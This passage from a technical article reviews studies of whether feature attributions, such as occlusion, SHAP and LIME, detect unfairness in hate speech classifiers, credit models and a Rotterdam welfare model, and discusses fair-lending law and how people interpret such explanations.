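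In this test, a low gradient score was therefore good evidence that a prediction was fair, but a high score was much weaker evidence of unfairness. The 2,000 unflagged predictions had a combined unfairness of about 180 points, so no more than about 18 of them could have shifted by 10 points or more.

Wang and colleagues compared this flag with the judgements of two language models, Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it to name the five or ten words that had mattered most, and flagged the prediction if an identity term was among them.

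| Reason for flagging | Flagged | Not flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B reports bias | 86 | 3,914 | 0.065 | 2.59 | – |
| Qwen3-4B names the term, 5 words | 2,063 | 1,904 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-4B names the term, 10 words | 2,176 | 1,474 | 2.93 | 1.56 | 0.070 |
| GPT-OSS-120B reports bias | 399 | 3,601 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 |
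| GPT-OSS-120B names the term, 5 words | 2,153 | 1,843 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-120B names the term, 10 words | 2,729 | 1,238 | 2.88 | 1.74 | 0.063 |
| Gradient score in the top half | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |

Qwen3-4B rarely labeled predictions as biased, and those it did were fairer than average. GPT-OSS-120B did better, as the predictions it labeled as biased were almost as unfair on average as those with high gradient scores. However, they accounted for only about 17 percent of all the unfairness, while the predictions with high gradient scores accounted for 98 percent.

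The lists of named words are the closest thing in this study to a top-k list, though they come from a language model rather than an attribution method. When Qwen3-4B left the identity term out of its five words, the average unfairness was still 1.49 points, about 16 times the average for predictions with low gradient scores. Extending the list to ten words made it less informative, as one would expect if the extra words are often identity terms that had little influence.

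A language model's stated reasons can also each look sensible but be inconsistent with one another. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, filling in seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of hateful and non-hateful sentences classified correctly) above 0.95. Yet changing only the group changed the verdict on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and 0.9 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

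Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates it missed for women, it described the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, yet it recognised an attack on a protected group in at least one other version of the sentence. Neither explanation would look suspicious alone, so an auditor has to compare the swapped versions to find the inconsistency, and the difference is already visible in the verdicts. A list of the most heavily weighted words may also miss this kind of unfairness, because the model gives too little weight to the word "women".

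### What the favourable result depends on

The unfairness score comes from replacing the identity term and occlusion from removing it, so they agree partly because they are two versions of the same test. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because attention and gradient scores come from the original comment alone, and attention did as well as plain occlusion on BERT.

The model's confidence could account for some of the remaining correlation. If a model gives a comment a 50 percent probability of being toxic, a change of 0.4 in the log-odds moves the probability by about 10 points. At 99.9 percent, the same change moves it by only 0.05 points. Near-certain predictions therefore tend to have low unfairness. If the auditor takes gradients of the probability, these predictions also have small gradients for every word, identity term or not. A high score might partly reflect the model's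 uncertainty about the comment, which would fit the finding that normalised attributions worked less well. Repeating the test with the gradient of an unrelated word in each comment would show how much of the correlation comes from confidence.

Wang and colleagues also knew which words to look for. Their list had up to 222 terms per gender. The detection results barely changed when they computed the reliance score from only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with the full list. Leaving words out therefore did little harm when those words referred to the same groups as the words they kept. The experiment doesn't cover proxies, however. A classifier that penalises African-American English may react to spelling and grammar in a comment that doesn't mention any group, and a reliance score computed from identity terms would not detect this.

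*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such shortcuts without a word list. A language model proposes patterns in the training texts, written as small tests that a program can run. The program keeps the patterns associated with a label. A language model then edits these patterns out of example texts to test whether the classifier's output changes. On Civil Comments, this method produced ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, which covered six of the eight annotated groups but missed male and female, the groups examined in many bias audits. The edits also showed that a classifier may not rely on a pattern even if it is strongly associated with a label in the data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern was associated with tenfold higher odds of a label, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it.

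In Wang and colleagues' tests, an explanation method's faithfulness did not predict whether it would find unfairness. Faithfulness can be measured by, for example, the drop in the model's confidence after masking the highest-ranked words. On BERT, masking the words chosen by DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the network, caused the largest drop, 16.08, but its correlation with unfairness was 0.40. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation, 0.66, but a drop of only 0.79. Faithfulness measures cover all the words in a comment and the effect of removing them, while an audit for bias has to measure the effect of changing one particular word. A published faithfulness benchmark is therefore a poor guide for choosing an audit method.

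### Choosing the fairest model

An auditor or developer may also want to compare models. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's average reliance score on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments predicted its average unfairness on new comments. They compared seven versions of each trained classifier and four versions of each chat model. As a baseline, they measured unfairness directly on the validation set.

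Some methods occasionally ranked the models well, but none consistently matched the baseline of direct measurement. For the chat models, direct measurement ranked all four versions correctly. It was also better at picking the fairest model, and it usually takes less computation. Swapping a race or gender term takes one extra run of the model, while occlusion removes each word in turn, which took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. No method, including direct measurement on the validation set, predicted differences between groups in accuracy or error rates better than chance.

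A method can rank predictions well within each model and still rank the models wrongly, because attributions may differ in scale between models. Suppose two comments have unfairness of 2 and 8 points in model A, with reliance scores of 0.1 and 0.4. In model B they have unfairness of 1 and 4 points, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The scores rank the comments perfectly within each model. But model A has a lower average score than model B (0.25 against 0.5), even though its average unfairness is twice as high. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing causes this problem by changing how a model's attributions behave.

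Models can also differ in whether they react to the presence of an identity term or to which group it names. A classifier might treat every mention of race as a sign of toxicity, equally for black and white people. Removing the term would then change the output a lot, but swapping it for another racial term would not change it. Training on swapped comments encourages this equal treatment. It cut BERT's average unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but nothing in the procedure stops the model from reacting to identity terms in general.

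An identity term may have a large attribution because the classifier is using it correctly. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so a good classifier has to use the word "women". They propose replacing the single attribution with two scores. A word's necessity is how often the prediction changes when a language model replaces the word, sometimes along with others. Its sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other words are replaced.

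In one of the BERT classifiers trained to detect hate speech, necessity in hateful statements was similar for "women" (0.82) and "Muslims" (0.89), but sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". The classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral or positive statements about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims. The difference in sufficiency reflected this bias, while the necessity scores mostly reflected the definition of hate speech.

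Balkır and colleagues also compared six classifiers using average SHAP and LIME scores, and found pairs that these scores could not distinguish. Two classifiers had SHAP scores of 0.39 and 0.37 for "Muslims", although one wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless statements about Muslims and the other flagged 22 percent. Across all six classifiers, both methods tracked false-positive rates better than these pairs suggest. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and false-positive rates was 0.88 for "women" and 0.52 for "Muslims". For LIME the figures were 0.52 and 0.89, and for sufficiency 0.88 and 0.92. Six classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion, but SHAP and LIME seem to be inconsistent rather than uninformative.

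Extreme reliance on identity terms is easier to see. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers to recognise medical occupations from biographies in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. Most of the classifiers failed to recognise any male nurses, and words such as "she" and "mrs." had large attributions. The exception, trained on text with the gendered words neutralised, recognised male nurses much better. In less skewed data, Brandl and colleagues found no relationship between a classifier's fairness and the quality of its explanations. They measured quality partly by agreement with the words people marked as relevant, so this result is only indirect evidence about the attributions of identity terms.

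### Penalising attributions during training

Developers can also use attributions to change a model. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise

L = L_task + α L_debias,

where L_task is the usual prediction error, L_debias is the average size of the attributions on identity terms, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α by balancing accuracy against fairness on a validation set.

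The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false-negative rates, the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. Other improvements depended on the group and the explanation method. For race in BERT, with Integrated Gradients attributions combined by their mean, the false-negative gap fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 percent. Average unfairness fell from 3.64 to 2.98 points, but the gap in false-positive rates rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points and the gap in accuracy from 1.63 to 3.34. Wang and colleagues also chose a separate model for each measure of fairness, so a developer who releases a single model may not get all of these reductions.

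Training on swapped comments reduced individual unfairness more, bringing the average for race down to about 0.55 points, compared with 1.47 for one of the attribution penalties. But it also widened BERT's gaps in error rates for race, and the false-negative gap rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Combining the two techniques reduced average unfairness to 0.001 points. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would also average near zero, so this figure means little without the combined model's accuracy.

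In an earlier experiment, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues compared an attribution penalty with deleting the identity terms (*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, 2020). They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, then ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing identity terms. They assumed none of the articles was hateful, so they counted every flag as a false alarm.

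| Training | False alarms on news articles | F1 score on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 67.9 |
| Identity terms deleted | 10.2% | 63.4 |
| Weak attribution penalty | 16.8% | 69.5 |
| Strong attribution penalty | 9.9% | 66.7 |

The F1 score combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The strong penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deletion did and weakened hate speech detection less. The difference in F1 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the advantage over deletion is plausible but small.

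Reducing a classifier's reliance on identity terms can also leave the groups concerned with less protection. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same debiasing technique to their own patterns, most of which contained identity terms, and to a list of insults. For all eight groups, the version using their patterns was more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones, a loss that counting only false alarms would not reveal.

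### Detecting bias after the penalty

Training a model to lower its attributions could also make it look fairer than it is. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with a penalty to reduce racial unfairness. Occlusion scores still tracked unfair predictions, as did L2 scores from plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLift (which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input). Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty used attention. Integrated Gradients also detected unfairness less well after training with gradient-based penalties.

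An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about models trained in this way. Wang and colleagues think this is because it considered only the size of the attributions, not their relation to unfairness. An auditor with a single model and no flip tests also sees only their size. The penalty lowers the attributions on identity terms, so they look reassuring, but they may still rank predictions accurately by unfairness. The auditor can use that ranking to decide which comments to test first, but needs the flip tests to find out how unfair the model is.

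## Audits of lending and welfare models

US lenders generally may not consider race or gender in underwriting, so they leave both out of their models. An auditor therefore often cannot change the applicant's race or gender in the input to test the model, the way an auditor of a hate speech classifier can swap one identity term in a comment for another. Neither attribute can appear in a list of the model's top features, however unequal the decisions are.

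A list of top features that omits gender can still include a proxy for it, such as "husband", the second most influential feature in the census-income model. Suppose a developer deletes the gender column, and the model adds 10 percentage points to the predicted probability of a high income for husbands and nothing for anyone else. If half of the men are husbands, this raises men's average prediction by 5 points. Without a gender column to flip, an auditor can change "husband" to "wife", which keeps the person married. If the prediction falls, the model treats married men and married women differently even without the gender column. If it stays the same, the model raises predictions for husbands and wives alike, and any gender gap from this column comes from a difference in the proportions of men and women recorded as married.

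Most proxies are harder to recognise than "husband". A credit file can contain hundreds of columns that are each slightly related to race, even though no single column is a close proxy for it.

### Ten lending models without race

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested how well explanation tools work on credit records. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues compared their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance with tools from seven technology companies. They trained four models on the records of about 313,000 credit card applicants to predict serious delinquency within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a larger neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, used all 652. The companies contributed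 six more models.

None of the researchers' four models used race, geography or income, so an auditor who looked for race among the top ten features would have passed all four. To measure disparities, the researchers inferred from names and addresses whether each applicant belonged to the minority group (Black or Hispanic) or the majority group (non-Hispanic white). They then computed the adverse impact ratio, the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. At cutoffs where 5 percent of approved applicants would be expected to default, the ratio ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across the ten models, and nine fell below 0.8, a benchmark that many lenders use.

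Blattner and colleagues caution that lenders would normally revise such models before using them, so the measured disparities are probably larger than those in real lending. The gaps also depend on which applicants the auditor compares. The average predicted risk of default was 9 to 12 percentage points higher for minority applicants. The researchers also split applicants into 32 cells by whether they were above or below the median on each of the model's five most important features. The average gap within cells was only 1 to 3 points.

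The smaller gap does not show that the models are free of discrimination. A model without race gives the same prediction to any two applicants with identical entries, so the gap disappears once the auditor controls for every input. Ferrara describes a test for opaque rankings that measures how strongly a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for a chosen set of features. If that set includes all of the model's inputs, the test should find no remaining dependence, even when one of the inputs is "husband". The auditor has to decide which features are legitimate reasons for a difference, since neither the test nor a ranking can establish that.

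### How a tool finds the drivers of a disparity

An ordinary importance list does little to explain a gap between groups, because the most important feature may have the same distribution in both groups and contribute nothing to the gap. Blattner and colleagues therefore asked the companies for the ten features that contributed most to each model's disparity, and gave them the inferred race of the applicants in the training data. Six companies took part, and the researchers' own versions brought the total to eleven approaches.

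Eight of them combined a feature's importance with its relation to race. The researchers' version of SHAP, for example, ranked features by their correlation with race, then picked the ten with the largest SHAP values from that ranking. One company trained a second model to predict race, computed SHAP values for both models, and multiplied them.

Two other approaches used the difference between the groups' average SHAP values. By completeness, these differences add up to the gap in average predictions:

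E[f | minority] − E[f | majority] = Σⱼ (E[φⱼ | minority] − E[φⱼ | majority]),

where f is the prediction and φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j. A gap of 12 points might consist of 7 points from past delinquencies, 6 from the share of available credit in use, and −1 from recent credit inquiries. How the calculation divides the gap among correlated features depends on the version of the Shapley value, as it does for a single prediction.

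The remaining three approaches did not use feature importance. Two removed or replaced unusual values of one feature at a time and recomputed the disparity. The third picked the ten features that together best predicted race, without using the lending model, so it would return the same list for any model trained on the same data.

### How far the lists agreed

For each pair of tools, Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the ten features the two had in common. They grouped the tools both by method and by how well the tools performed in tests described below.

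| Tools compared with each other | Features in common, models with 44 features | Features in common, models with 652 features |
|---|---|---|
| Three best-performing tools | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Five middling tools | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Three weakest tools | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All tools based on SHAP | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| LIME and permutation importance | 8.0 | 3.3 |

Two lists of ten features drawn at random would share 2.3 features on average if drawn from 44, but only 0.15 if drawn from 652. The best tools' agreement on the large models is therefore more impressive than it looks, while the weakest tools agreed less on the small models than random lists would.

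Six approaches used SHAP values, but on the larger models any two of them typically shared only two features out of ten. Knowing that an auditor used SHAP is therefore not enough to predict which features the audit will list.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tools may pick closely related features, such as mortgage payments 30 days late and those 60 days late. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broad categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the best tools agreed on 6.8 of ten for the larger models and the SHAP tools on 3.6. Broader categories also produce more matches by chance, so the increase in agreement overstates how much of the disagreement was between closely related features.

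The lists also varied from model to model. With the same tool, the ten-feature lists for XGBoost and the larger neural network had an average of 3.6 features in common, although both models were trained on the same applicants and had similar gaps in average predictions. Blattner and colleagues think the two models learned different correlations. If so, both lists could be right, and a lender that replaces one model with the other would need a new list.

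### Did the listed features account for the gap?

Blattner and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate because nobody knew the true drivers of disparity in these models. They instead checked whether the listed features did better than features chosen at random.

One test resampled the applicants until a listed feature had roughly the same distribution in both groups, then recomputed the disparity. For XGBoost, equalising an explanation tool's top three features raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for three random features. For logistic regression, the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. The smaller advantage makes sense because a feature chosen at random from the 44 will often be important.

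With one feature equalised at a time, the tools that used feature importance beat the random choice in most cases (98 percent for the SHAP-based tools, 88 percent for LIME and permutation importance). The tools that ignored importance beat it in only 19 percent.

Passing this test does not prove that the model uses the listed features. Suppose a model uses only late payments, but the data also include the number of calls from debt collectors. Resampling applicants so that both groups have had the same number of calls will also make their late payments more similar, so the disparity will shrink. The test attributes to a feature the effects of everything correlated with it, much as conditional Shapley values do.

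The second test avoids this problem by changing only the ten listed features, in the direction that should help minority applicants. The results were much weaker for the larger models. The table gives the gap between the groups' average predictions, in standard deviations of the predictions.

| Model | Original gap | After changing the ten listed features | After changing ten random features |
|---|---|---|---|
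| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Small neural network | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Larger neural network | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The ten listed features accounted for nearly the whole gap in the logistic regression and about a tenth of it in XGBoost. In the small neural network, changing random features closed more of the gap than changing the listed ones did, so the test itself may be unreliable.

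The changes could even widen the disparity in approvals. When the lender approves only applicants with a predicted default risk below 10 percent, the changes lowered XGBoost's average adverse impact ratio from 0.63 to 0.51. The same change to a complex model can raise some applicants' predicted risk and lower others', so a change that helps on average may still push some applicants above the cutoff.

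Together, the two tests suggest that the better lists show which part of the credit file a disparity comes from. But for a model with hundreds of inputs, they do not show which specific columns produce it. An auditor could reasonably report that a gap is related to past delinquencies, but not that it is due to the ten delinquency columns on the list.

Blattner and colleagues also tested the original lists on applicants from areas with more Black and Hispanic households, where the minority share was 28 percent instead of 20. The lists mostly still did better than randomly chosen features, but in the larger neural network, the top three features raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.19 and three random ones raised it by 0.20.

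### Removing the listed features

US lenders have long reduced disparities by finding the features that contribute most to them, then transforming or dropping those features. Two companies recommended this for the researchers' models. For XGBoost, one attempt reduced the disparity but made the predictions much less accurate, and the other made them less accurate without reducing the disparity.

The near-copies discussed earlier are a likely reason. A model retrained without the column for payments 60 days late can use the columns for 30 and 90 days instead, and the disparity returns. Deleting enough columns to prevent this also removes information about who will repay.

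Automated searches did better. The researchers built one that trained the model to minimise prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the gap between the groups' average predictions. Raising the penalty step by step produces a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. Another search added an adversary, a second model trained to predict race from the first model's predictions. A third tested many combinations of features and training settings without using race, and compared disparities only afterwards.

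With a cutoff of 20 percent predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56 percent of minority applicants and 78 percent of other applicants. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised approvals of minority applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and approvals of other applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points. The adverse impact ratio therefore rose from about 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.88. But these models also approved more minority applicants who later defaulted, an increase of 7 to 16 points. The alternatives kept most of their advantage on applicants from the other areas.

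In one exception, dropping features from a company's model substantially improved its adverse impact ratio with little loss of performance, but did not narrow the gap in average predictions. Some of the logistic regressions also improved, but partly because the researchers had replaced the dropped features with others.

Removing a feature can also work on smaller tables, where a retrained model has fewer substitutes for it. In *FairLay-ML*, whose datasets had about ten to twenty columns, LIME gave a very clear explanation for only four of 24 unfair models. Masking the feature it identified made three of those four fairer without loss of accuracy. In one model, native country was a proxy for race, and the entry "South Africa" lowered the predicted probability by 0.02.

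Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had already reported that feature dropping failed in a workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They concluded that the traditional link between finding the drivers of a disparity and reducing it may be weaker for machine learning models. A list of top explanatory features can therefore describe a model accurately but be of little help in fixing it.

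### Predicting the attribute from the explanations

The attributions of all the columns together might reveal the protected attribute even if no single column does. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. By their definition, a model achieves equal treatment if people's Shapley values, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute.

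One reason not to rely on simpler checks is that the attribute's own Shapley value can be zero, in both the interventional and conditional versions, even though outcomes depend on the attribute. Suppose a lender's score takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. Applicants with scores of −1 or 1 belong to group A, and those with −2 or 2 belong to group B. The model does not use group membership, so its interventional value is zero. The average score is 0 in both groups, so its conditional value is also zero. But a lender who approves scores above 1.5 will approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

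Examining the other features one at a time can also miss a difference between groups. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂, where the two features are independent and each equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. One group is the people whose two values match, and the other is those whose values differ. Each feature's attributions then have the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in the first group scores 0, while everyone in the second scores 1 or −1.

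The test therefore uses the whole set of attributions:

1. Divide the data into three parts and train the model on the first, unless it already exists.
2. Compute Shapley values for the people in the second part, leaving out the protected attribute's own value if the model has one. Train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values.
3. Apply the inspector to the third part and calculate its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.
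4. Test whether the AUC differs from 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

Mougan and colleagues applied this test to an XGBoost model of incomes in US census data. For white and Black people, the inspector's AUC was 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.612 to 0.627). When they assigned people to groups at random, it was 0.501, with an interval that included 0.5. The model therefore fails the test for this pair of groups.

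#### What a positive result establishes

The result shows that the features the model uses contribute differently to its predictions for white people than for Black people. This is more informative than a correlation in the data, which was present in Ferrara's simulation even when the model did not use the proxy.

However, a positive result does not show that the model applies a different rule to each group. Suppose a lender's score depends only on length of credit history, so any two applicants with equally long histories get the same score. Suppose also that this length is normally distributed in both groups with the same spread. The Shapley value is then the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the average length. If the two groups' averages differ by 0.43 standard deviations, an inspector will reach an AUC of 0.62, the same as in the census example.

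Ferrara, who co-wrote the paper, goes further and writes that beating chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". That claim is true only if "treating" has the paper's special meaning.

The test can also be positive when outcomes hardly differ. In a model predicting long commutes, the inspector could distinguish Asian from Black people with an AUC of 0.68 from the explanations, but only 0.50 from the predictions. Mougan and colleagues regard such cases as unequal treatment that demographic parity misses. That may be so, but the difference in explanations could also be harmless. For example, a score might be the sum of income and savings, with one group tending to have high income and low savings and the other the reverse. The explanations would then differ between the groups, although the same formula applies to everyone and the scores are equal.

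A negative result can also be misleading. Suppose a model adds 10 points for men and otherwise uses only income, which in this population is unrelated to gender. The inspector is not given gender's own attribution, and the income attributions are alike for men and women, so it cannot predict gender better than chance. The test would miss this direct reliance on gender, which a single flip test would catch. A weak inspector may also find nothing where a better one would detect a difference. For one XGBoost model, a decision tree inspector reached an AUC of 0.63, while a logistic regression reached 0.82. With a large sample, even an AUC of 0.51 can be statistically significant, so the size of the AUC is more useful than whether the test is significant.

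### Changing the inputs of a welfare model

Outside investigators rarely obtain a model that an institution has used. In a well-known exception, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained a machine learning model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to score welfare recipients for fraud risk and help choose whom to investigate. They published their findings in 2023.

The model's 315 inputs included gender, age and knowledge of Dutch, so the journalists could change a person's characteristics, run the model again and compare the scores. They reported that being a woman, being a parent and not speaking fluent Dutch were among the characteristics that raised a person's score.

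A list of the top ten features would have been a poor substitute because it would cover about 3 percent of the inputs. Gender could easily be missing from the list and still affect every woman's score. Language ability could also be missing if the data recorded it in several nearly identical columns, but changing all of those columns together would still show their joint effect.

By changing inputs, an auditor can show that the model relies directly on gender. But how many more women the city investigated also depends on the other characteristics of the women and men on welfare, so to measure that difference the auditor has to compare the scores or investigation rates of real recipients.

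### What the law requires

US fair-lending law has two doctrines. As Blattner and colleagues described it in July 2023, disparate treatment concerns lenders who treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and it generally rules out using race or gender in an underwriting model. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. A claim of disparate impact has three steps:

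1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disproportionate adverse effect.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The plaintiff shows that another practice could reasonably meet that need with less adverse effect.

A feature ranking settles none of these steps. The first requires a comparison of approval rates or prices. The second requires evidence that a feature predicts repayment, and regulators have also looked for an understandable connection between the feature and repayment. The third requires an alternative model, and the automated searches found one more reliably than the lists did. Some lenders still avoid searches that use race during training because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment.

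A feature ranking is more relevant to disparate treatment, because it can draw attention to a feature so closely tied to race that it amounts to a proxy. Whether it does depends on what else the feature contributes to the prediction, which its rank does not show.

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. An April 2025 executive order made enforcing them a low priority for agencies, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but, as of 2023, had not ruled on whether the credit act allows them. Where only disparate-treatment claims remain, a gap in outcomes is no longer enough on its own to establish discrimination, so auditors focus more on whether a model relies directly on the sensitive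 attribute or deliberately uses proxies for it.

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts people of a given origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The directive covers social protection and services available to the public, so it can apply to models used for welfare or lending.

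Knowledge of Dutch could be such a neutral criterion. A court assessing it would need to know whether it led to higher scores or more investigations for people of some origins, and whether the city could have detected fraud without it. Fluency's rank among the 315 inputs would not show either of these things. Once a claimant has established facts from which the court may presume discrimination, the directive requires the defendant to prove that there was none.

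## What people conclude when a sensitive feature is highlighted

An accurate attribution helps an audit only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. The audit's detection and false-alarm rates therefore depend on the reader as well as the method. Suppose a method lists gender for 90 percent of the models that rely on it and 30 percent of those that don't, and a reader calls a model biased 60 percent of the time when gender is listed and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Together they flag 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56 percent of the models that rely on gender and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the others. The method's two rates differ by 60 points and the reader's by 40, but the combined rates differ by only 24 (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). If the reader calls models biased equally often whether or not gender is listed, the combined rates are the same, however accurate the method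 is.

### Deciding whether to deploy a model

The heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested often highlighted a planted tag even in models that didn't use it. To find out how people interpret such explanations, they asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. A randomly chosen group received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

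Participants saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, TCAV scores for named concepts, a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction, or the prediction alone. The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
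| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led participants without a warning to reject the faulty models. Among those with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected them, with a median rating of 2. The warning did not help participants who saw no explanation, since they gave the faulty models a higher median rating than the sound ones.

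Among participants without a warning, those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave sound models a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a 3, while those shown no explanation gave both a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor with a single model would have no second rating to compare it with. Participants shown influential training images gave a median rating of 3 in every condition, so the images made those without a warning more cautious but didn't help them distinguish sound models from faulty ones.

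TCAV may have done better because it gives each named concept its own score, so a participant can look up a suspicious signal instead of spotting it in a heatmap.

### Rating predictions for racial bias

Wang and colleagues found that some attributions track unfair predictions by hate speech classifiers. They also tested whether people can use these attributions. Six annotators judged 48 comments related to race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. They first decided whether a comment was toxic, then saw three explanations of the model's prediction and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each one suggested reliance on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers correlated these ratings with the unfairness they had measured by changing the group named in the comment.

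| Explanation | Shows direction of effect | Correlation with unfairness | Interpretability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | No | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | No | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | No | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, mean | Yes | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The best explanation method accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in unfairness. If each comment counts as one observation, the 95 percent confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. More seriously, nobody rated the predictions without an explanation. Annotators may have guessed from the comment alone which predictions would change with the group, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed.

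The L2 version of gradient times input did well in the automatic test, and annotators found it the easiest explanation to interpret, but it was among the least useful to them. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a display just because people say they understand it.

### Overriding a model that uses gendered words

Many people who see highlighted features are deciding whether to follow the model's recommendation about one person, rather than auditing the model. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied such decisions with 600 lay participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

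One group saw no explanation. Another saw LIME highlights from a model that used only task-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third group saw highlights from a model that used only words predictive of gender. These included pronouns and the words "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering".

The researchers selected biographies on which the two models made the same predictions. Both models mistook three of the four women professors for teachers but none of the three men professors. They also mistook three of the four men teachers for professors but none of the three women teachers. The highlighted words were therefore the only difference between the two groups that saw explanations.

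After the task, participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 among those who saw task-related words highlighted and 2.54 among those who saw gendered words highlighted. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the task-related group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the gendered group about 78 percent of the time. Most participants therefore got the right idea from the highlights about what the model used, though one of the three questions behind the rating asked directly whether considering the highlighted words was fair. If participants were judging outcomes, they were wrong to rate the models differently, because both models made the same errors about the same men and women.

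Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlights were gendered rather than task-related, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study from the University of Texas. Those overrides were no more accurate. Participants classified 59.5 percent of the biographies correctly without an explanation, 58.0 percent with gendered highlights and 56.9 percent with task-related ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Following every recommendation would have given 57.1 percent accuracy, so overrides in all three groups introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

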